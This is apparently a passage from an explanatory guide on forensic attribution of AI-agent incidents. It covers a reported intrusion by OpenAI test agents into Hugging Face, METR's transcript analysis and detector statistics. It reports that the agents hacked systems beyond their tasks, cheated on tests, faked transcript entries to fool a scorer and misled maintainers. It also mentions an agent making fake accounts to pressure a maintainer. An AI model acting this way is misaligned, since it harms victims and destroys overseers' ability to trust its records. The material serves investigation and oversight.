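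Together, the sandbox and platform logs are stronger evidence than either set alone, because the sandbox logs show what the agents tried to do and the platform logs show what happened. The total is a minimum, since Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) presented the reconstruction on July 27, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, so the reconstruction isn't how Hugging Face first identified OpenAI. It is still good evidence of how the attack unfolded.

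Matching logs requires correcting for differences between the computers' clocks. Here is an invented example in which both logs record the same three uploads:

| File | Time in the sandbox log | Time in the platform log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| report-7f3a | 10:02:15 | 10:00:44 | 91 seconds |
| report-c09e | 10:31:40 | 10:30:10 | 90 seconds |
| report-51bd | 11:15:02 | 11:13:33 | 89 seconds |

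The sandbox clock is about 90 seconds ahead, so the investigator subtracts 90 seconds from all its timestamps. If the difference grew steadily during the day, the correction would have to grow too.

Even with accurate clocks, time alone can be a poor basis for a match. Suppose a platform receives ten unrelated uploads a minute and the investigator accepts any upload within two seconds of the time in the sandbox log. That four-second window contains an average of 0.67 unrelated uploads, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − *e*^(−0.67), or about 49%. If the investigator also requires a file name that only one in 1,000 unrelated uploads would share, the chance falls to about one in 1,500. Distinctive names, credentials and pieces of code are therefore much better evidence than matching times.

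The first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction of this attack dates from 02:28 UTC on July 9, but OpenAI says its agents first ran code in the Modal customer's sandbox at 08:30. The gap is so close to six hours that it could be a time-zone mistake. However, Hugging Face counted submissions as well as commands, so the agents may have been sending submissions to the sandbox before they could run code there. OpenAI's finding that agents were sharing a method for exploiting the sandbox by 03:32 fits that explanation.

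The records match more closely on when the attack peaked. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the reconstruction, shows activity spiking on the third day, July 11. METR's investigators found that agents' messages to one another peaked on the same day. This is useful confirmation because Hugging Face and OpenAI recorded the two sets of activity separately.

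METR's investigators had to reconstruct many of their times, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent. They looked for points where an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They then estimated the times in between:

*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*m* − *m*₁) / (*m*₂ − *m*₁),

where *m* is an action's position in the transcript, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the positions of the nearest known times, *t*₁ and *t*₂. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:20 at entry 300, the estimate for entry 250 is 10:10.

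To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered the easiest parts of the transcripts. The estimated times are good enough to follow the course of the attack, but not to tell reliably which of two agents made a discovery first if the discoveries were minutes apart.

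An operator can use the same approach to find out which of its own agents caused an alert. Alibaba's researchers reportedly did this with their ROME agent by matching firewall alerts to training logs. Matches across several separate runs would be more convincing than a single match, since one burst of network traffic can coincide with an agent's work by chance.

### False entries in the agents' own transcripts

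METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded the agents' reasoning, their commands and the results. About 1,200 agents had found one another through a message board they improvised on Artifactory, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts are the best evidence of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the agents that joined at the busiest time were trying to learn how the test scored them.

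Transcripts also help establish whether the operator authorised the attack. The agent's instructions for each ExploitGym task were to use one particular flaw in its assigned target. Agents later received assignments from other agents, but METR's investigators found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. With MJ Rathbun, by contrast, the only account of the operator's instructions came from the operator.

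However, at least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained a command or result that the agent had successfully faked. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have displayed "REAL", but that command had never run, and the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". An investigator who treated the transcript as a complete record would have been wrong about what the computer did.

All the faked entries that METR's investigators found were small, obvious tests, and none changed the main account of the attack. The investigators think 7% is probably too low, because their search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. They also note that a good enough fake might leave no evidence. They consider large-scale deception unlikely because they would have expected to find some fakes that were better than the crude tests but still imperfect.

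When the agents falsified records, they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. Many had impossible tasks and had cheated, and they believed the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they got the answers. OpenAI had never set up that check. METR's investigators found little reasoning about hiding from people, though agents sometimes misled Hugging Face, as when one described a malicious pull request as "Temporary CI network diagnostics".

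Many of the fakes came to light because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. The agent that ran the "SPOOFTEST" experiment reacted with excitement when it worked. Investigators can't count on an agent to be this open if it expects them to read its reasoning. Hugging Face's logs are a safer check, because they should contain a request matching any command an agent really sent there.

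OpenAI's report appears to contradict METR's on this point. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its "graders or monitors ultimately see". METR's investigators say, with examples, that agents altered results in the transcripts they examined. Both could be right if the graders and monitors used different logs from the ones METR received, but neither report says so. METR's account is better documented, so an investigator should assume a company's main transcripts can contain false entries and ask how each log was made.

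Names on the message board were unreliable because any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages, and 19 of them had published keys by the end of that day. However, nothing independent connected a key to a particular agent. METR's investigators could usually identify who had posted a message by finding the action that posted it in an agent's transcript.

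### What METR's investigators could not check

The investigators tested how complete their records were by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the main board. They found the exact action that had written 93 of them and a likely author for six more, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This slightly overstates what the sample can establish, because with one unexplained message in 100, the true share written by authors outside the transcripts could still be about 5%. They also estimated that the transcripts were missing nearly a tenth of these agents' activity on the board, partly because some of their computing environments had been reset.

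OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack. It later provided 1,196 transcripts, including some of the same ones, by searching for every ExploitGym agent that had interacted with the main board during the period. An outside investigator should ask for everything that matches a simple, stated search, because a company's selection of relevant records can leave out most of the relevant activity even if the company is trying to help.

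The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and couldn't search its systems directly. They also had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't test how it behaved in similar situations. OpenAI set the dates, approved the questions the investigation would cover, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

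The investigators had more than a thousand long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators didn't catch it lying but weren't confident that they would have. Repeating the analysis with a different model would have been a useful check, although two models can make the same mistake.

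Agents could also have altered old messages before OpenAI copied the message board. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, a day after agents had regained administrator control of Artifactory. The investigators saw some agents try to change or delete messages but saw none succeed, and they thought it unlikely that anyone had significantly altered the copy. An earlier copy would have removed most of this doubt.

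### Evidence that outsiders found later

Agents also left evidence on public websites. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September 2026, describes how outsiders found it. Three of its authors had learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their company's web product in June. While investigating, they found a series of shortened links, each containing a piece of code and the address of the next link. Together, the pieces formed a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. Another series of links referred to OpenAI's Artifactory server.

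The team collected more links from the same period and recovered more than 80,000 payloads. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched ones from its own investigation, but it hadn't known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months. The credentials in the payloads no longer worked because Hugging Face had cancelled them in July.

This is valuable confirmation because the links were on a service that neither company ran. But the outsiders had a much easier task than Hugging Face did on July 16, because OpenAI had already admitted its role. Without that admission, they could have identified the target from a program for scanning Hugging Face's network, but not the attacker. The reference to Artifactory would have been as ambiguous as the hostname in Hugging Face's logs.

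### What to ask a provider

A victim that suspects a particular provider's model should send the provider details it can search for, such as exact times with their time zone, unusual file names, hostnames and short passages from the intruder's code. The victim can send hashes of stolen credentials instead of the credentials themselves, and the provider can compare them with hashes of any credentials it finds. The victim should save copies of its own logs before rebuilding any servers, because the provider's answer may raise new questions about those logs.

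The request should cover the company's own tests as well as its customers' activity. If OpenAI had searched only its customers' records in July, it would probably have found nothing, because the agents were running in its research environment. If the company finds nothing, the victim should ask which records it searched, which dates they covered and whether it had already deleted any.

Sometimes the operator and the provider are different organisations. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that during one of its tests in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer could have mistaken these accounts for several people who agreed with one another. The code-hosting site might have been able to connect the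 accounts through their logins, but only the institute, as the operator, would know what it had told the agent to do. An investigator who identified the model as Claude would have gone first to Anthropic, not to the institute.

### Where the trail can end

If an intruder runs an open-weight model on its own computers, there is no model provider to ask, so the investigator has to ask each host who rented a server, opened an account or connected from a particular address. OpenAI's agents used a hacked sandbox and an account whose login details had leaked, so the registered owners were victims rather than suspects. Each host can at best identify the previous step, and the trail ends at the first host that kept no logs or won't share them.

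An operator can also divide the work among several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Each provider then sees only the requests sent to its own model, but an agent's software usually includes the earlier steps of the task in each request. One provider may therefore have a record of work that another company's model did. If the operator gives each model a separate small task, however, the providers may each be unable to recognise the attack.

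A provider may also refuse to answer. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and in many countries a court can order a company to hand over records. But getting an order takes time, during which the company may delete its logs, and the process is much harder if the company is abroad. Schneier predicts that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The company would then have more reason to stay silent, and its government might support it.

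In this case, OpenAI found the evidence itself and volunteered the information. METR's investigators also depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and they admit that they considered how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite outsiders in. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face would still have had its logs, the hostname and good reason to suspect an agent, but it might not have been able to show whether OpenAI was running the agent or was another victim.

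## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

Most investigators get no admission like OpenAI's. They have to decide how much weight to give a detector's flag or an odd schedule, then word their finding so that readers don't think it is stronger than it is.

### What a flag is worth

The arithmetic is easier with odds than with probabilities. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

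Suppose that either an agent (A) or a person (H) made each commit, and that some commits show a piece of evidence, E. The share of all commits that are agent-made and show E is P(E|A) × P(A), where P(E|A) is the probability of E if an agent made the commit. The share that are human-made and show E is P(E|H) × P(H). An investigator with a commit that shows E can ignore all the commits that don't. The odds that an agent made it are therefore the first share divided by the second:

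P(A|E) / P(H|E) = [P(E|A) / P(E|H)] × [P(A) / P(H)].

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. The last fraction is the odds before anyone looked at the evidence. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if an agent was responsible than if a human was.

Studies of detectors rarely state a likelihood ratio, but it can be calculated from the figures they publish. The best detector in the full test by Horikawa and colleagues had a recall of 0.497 and a precision of 0.332 when agents made 5.9% of the commits. In 100,000 such commits, 5,900 are agent-made, and the detector flags about 2,930 of them. Those are 33.2% of all its flags, so it must also flag about 5,900 of the 94,100 human commits, a false positive rate of 6.3%. The likelihood ratio is 49.7/6.3, or about 8.

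| Probability before the test | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 5.9% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 89% | 35% |

Depending on the starting probability, the same flag can leave an investigator almost sure that a person made the commit or fairly confident that an agent did. A flag raises the probability that an agent made the commit above 50% only if it started above about 11%. A clean result is weak evidence too, since it only roughly halves the odds (last column).

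The starting probability should come from something other than the evidence under test, such as the share of the repository's recent commits that agents signed. If a maintainer sets it at 50% because the commit message is suspiciously long, and then runs a detector that relies mostly on message length, the maintainer has counted the length twice.

A likelihood ratio also applies only to the explanations it compares. The ratio of 8 compares signed agent commits with a mix of everything labelled human. If the realistic alternative is a person who pasted the code and the message from a chatbot, the ratio could be close to 1, because similar models would have written the text either way. MJ Rathbun's 59-hour run, for example, was strong evidence only against a person posing as an agent.

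### Clues that share a cause

A second piece of evidence strengthens a finding only if it adds information to the first. XGBoost, another detector in the same study, had a recall of 0.473 and a precision of 0.184, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. If both detectors flag a commit, their ratios of 8 and 3.6 can be multiplied only if the detectors' results are independent given who wrote the commit. The product, 29, would raise the probability of an agent from 5.9% to 64%.

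Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the detectors make their mistakes independently. They probably don't, because both respond strongly to long messages. The correct second ratio compares only commits that the first detector has already flagged:

combined ratio = [P(E₁|A) / P(E₁|H)] × [P(E₂|E₁, A) / P(E₂|E₁, H)].

Suppose XGBoost flags 80% of the agent commits that the first detector flagged, and 70% of the human commits that it flagged. These figures are invented, since the study doesn't report how often the detectors agree. The second flag then multiplies the odds of an agent by only 1.14, which raises the chance from 33% to 36%. Without such figures, it is more cautious to use the stronger detector alone and stay at 33%.

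Message length can overlap with clues that look unrelated to it. Horikawa and colleagues compared random pairs of Claude Code and human commits within each repository. In the median repository, the share of pairs in which Claude Code's message had more words was 69 percentage points higher than the share in which the human's did. For the number of distinct words and symbols in the added code, the difference was 26 points. But when the human commits were matched for size, a detector that read only the code scored an AUC of 0.533 on Claude Code's commits, barely better than guessing. A reviewer who treats a long message, a large change and a rich vocabulary in the code as separate clues may therefore be counting the same evidence three times.

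Before multiplying the ratios for two clues, an investigator can check whether one innocent explanation would cover both. A conscientious developer who made a big change and explained it fully would produce all three of the reviewer's clues, so they should count roughly as one. The same developer couldn't also push a different, suitable correction seconds after each of 40 failed tests. That clue needs a separate innocent explanation, so the investigator can multiply its ratio by theirs with more confidence.

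### Counting a population

A detector that is too weak to judge one commit can still help to estimate how many commits are agent-made. If the true share is *y*, the recall is *r* and the false positive rate is *f*, the share that the detector flags is

*d* = *ry* + *f*(1 − *y*), so *y* = (*d* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Suppose the best detector flags 1,000 of a project's 10,000 commits. The formula gives (0.100 − 0.063)/(0.497 − 0.063), or about 8.6%, so agents made about 860 commits. The detector flagged only about 430 of those. The other 570 or so flags are on human commits, so the estimate can be right even though most of the flags are wrong. The calculation doesn't show which flags are wrong.

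The estimate depends on the error rates being right for this project. If the false positive rate were 8% instead of 6.3%, the same 1,000 flags would give an agent share of 4.8%, and at 10% the share would be zero. Analyzing more commits reduces the random error in the estimate but doesn't correct for a wrong error rate.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used this correction to estimate the share of Python code on GitHub that was written by AI. The version published in *Science* (2026) covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, an announcement by IT:U, the university of one of the researchers, dates that figure to late 2024.

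Daniotti and colleagues trained their classifier on functions known to be written by a person or a model. They collected about 4,000 human-written functions, including code from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description, so the human and machine examples did much the same things. The classifier, a fine-tuned version of the code model GraphCodeBERT, reached an AUC of 0.964 on held-out examples. The researchers then applied it to real functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, and corrected the totals for its known errors.

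The main assumption is that error rates measured on this constructed set also hold for millions of real functions. It has some support, because the corrected share was about zero in 2020, as it should have been, and jumped after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. But a false positive rate that was right for 2020 could still be wrong for 2024 if people had changed how they write code. Horikawa and colleagues found that the size of code changes in commits labelled human shifted mostly after 2024, which is mildly reassuring about the 29% but is also a reason not to use the same error rates today.

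The machine-written examples all came from three OpenAI models. If developers used other models whose code the classifier recognised less often, the true share was higher than 29%. The 2025 version estimated 30.1% for the United States and 11.7% for China, but some of that gap could reflect developers in the two countries using different models, or the use in China of another code-hosting site, Gitee, as the researchers point out.

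A high error rate matters less when the share of AI-written code is large. If a classifier catches 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, and AI wrote 29% of the functions, it would flag 33.2% of them. If its false positive rate were actually 15%, the corrected estimate of the AI-written share would fall from 29% to 24%, a noticeable change that would not alter the main conclusion.

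The study doesn't provide a way to judge one developer. To follow individuals over time, Daniotti and colleagues averaged the results over eight functions, and found that averaging over more functions reduced the measurement error. With the invented rates of 90% and 10%, an estimate from eight functions by someone who used AI for 30% of their code would have a standard error of about 21 percentage points. The study also measures whether AI wrote the code, not whether it acted autonomously. The earliest pull request by a coding agent in AIDev dates from December 24, 2024, so almost all the AI-written code in the estimate must have come from autocompletion and chatbots.

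### What forensic scientists and courts expect of a method

Forensic scientists often report a likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the court, which has heard the rest of the evidence. A 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes includes an example scale for putting ratios into words, on which a ratio between 2 and 10 counts as "weak support". The best commit detector has a likelihood ratio of 8, so a report that called its flag "strong evidence" would be misleading.

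Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering an expert in a US federal court to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Expert testimony that relied on a commit detector would have to meet that standard. Which standard applies is less clear if someone who merely ran the detector presents its output.

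Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap by applying the same standard to machine output offered without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules released it for public comment in August 2025. In the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (May 2026), the committee's chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman, says most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Commenters disagreed about whether courts needed the rule yet, and whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it. The committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert, but decided on May 7 not to put the new version out for comment.

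Rule 707 is not in force in December 2026, and won't be soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule is necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter from LCJ, a group that lobbies on court rules. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026), which reposts official notices, lists two evidence rules among the amendments now proposed, but not Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

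The draft's explanatory note is still a useful checklist for anyone judging a detector. Here it is applied to the best commit detector:

| What the draft note tells judges to consider | The commit detector |
|---|---|
| Is the training data representative of the case? | It covers 1,226 established repositories, but only signed agent work and none by Codex |
| Has anyone validated the method in similar circumstances? | Yes for known agents in new repositories; it performed badly on agents missing from its training data |
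| Can someone reproduce or audit the output? | The researchers released a replication package |
| Have independent people evaluated it? | The published results come from the team that built it |
| Can the other side learn how it works? | An expert could show which words and symbols raised the score |

The note sets a stricter standard for systems that nobody can explain. A court should usually exclude their output unless an expert can show, for example through validation studies, that the process has a low error rate. This standard would apply to fine-tuned code models, and their published error rates on unfamiliar software would not help to meet it.

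The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for evidence that may have been fabricated with generative AI. To force an inquiry, a party would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the item. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Dividing the burden this way would suit disputes over agents' transcripts and server logs, which are easy to forge and just as easy to dismiss as forged. It would also be fair when a project accuses a contributor.

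### A class accused on a chatbot's word

The open-tv dispute remains unsettled, but a case from student writing is better documented. In May 2023, Rolling Stone reported that an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce had pasted students' last three assignments into ChatGPT twice, asking each time whether it had written them. The instructor told the class that work ChatGPT labeled as its own both times would get a zero. The university later said that several students had been cleared and that one had admitted using ChatGPT.

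The test had no known error rate, and a simple check would have shown that it was unreliable. ChatGPT couldn't look up whether it had produced a passage, so its answer was only plausible text. When other people submitted older human writing, including part of the instructor's own doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT labeled that as its own too. If a chatbot labels human work as its own about as often as it does text it actually produced, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and its answer is almost no evidence of who wrote the passage.

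Asking ChatGPT a second time whether it had written an essay didn't make the result more reliable, because whatever produced a "yes" the first time was still there the second time. One student's admission doesn't validate the method either, since a test that flags everyone will always flag those who did use ChatGPT.

At least one student answered an accusation of using AI with the saved history of a Google Docs file, which showed the essay developing. The equivalent in software is a record of edits or a series of early commits. Such a record is good evidence against someone having pasted in a finished file, but weaker evidence against the use of an agent, because agents can also work in small steps. An accuser should ask for these records before stating a conclusion, and should tell the accused which method raised the suspicion and how often it is wrong.

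### A finding in four parts

An investigator is rarely equally sure about content, autonomy, identity and operator, so a finding should address each one separately. "Not established" is an acceptable conclusion for any of them.

The finding below concerns an invented pull request that added a hidden download to a project's release script. The request was not marked as an agent's work. Agents had signed 12% of the project's recent commits. Starting from that rate, the detector's flag alone would raise the chance that an agent wrote the request to about 52%. The investigator set the percentages in the table by judgement after considering all the evidence, not by formula.

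| Question | Finding and confidence | Evidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A model probably wrote most of the added code (80–90%) | Calls to several library functions that have never existed; a detector's flag, counted together with the long messages as one clue | Drafts or an editing record showing that a person wrote it |
| Autonomy | An agent very likely made the corrections without approval of each step (over 95%) | The hosting site's log shows 46 corrections over 31 hours, each suited to a different error and most within 30 seconds of a failed test | Signs that someone had prepared the errors and corrections in advance |
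| Identity | Not established | The messages resemble Claude Code's, but another agent could have the same habits or instructions | A provider's logs containing the same unusual strings at the same times |
| Operator | Not established | The changes came through one contributor's account; the contributor says someone stole the access token | Login and device records, or payment records for the agent |

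The finding also needs a date, a list of the records the investigator requested but didn't get, and the contributor's reply. In this case, the project could truthfully announce that an agent very likely made the change through the contributor's account. It couldn't say that the contributor ran the agent, that Claude made the change, or that the agent chose by itself to add the download. The log shows how the agent corrected its errors, but not what instructions it received.
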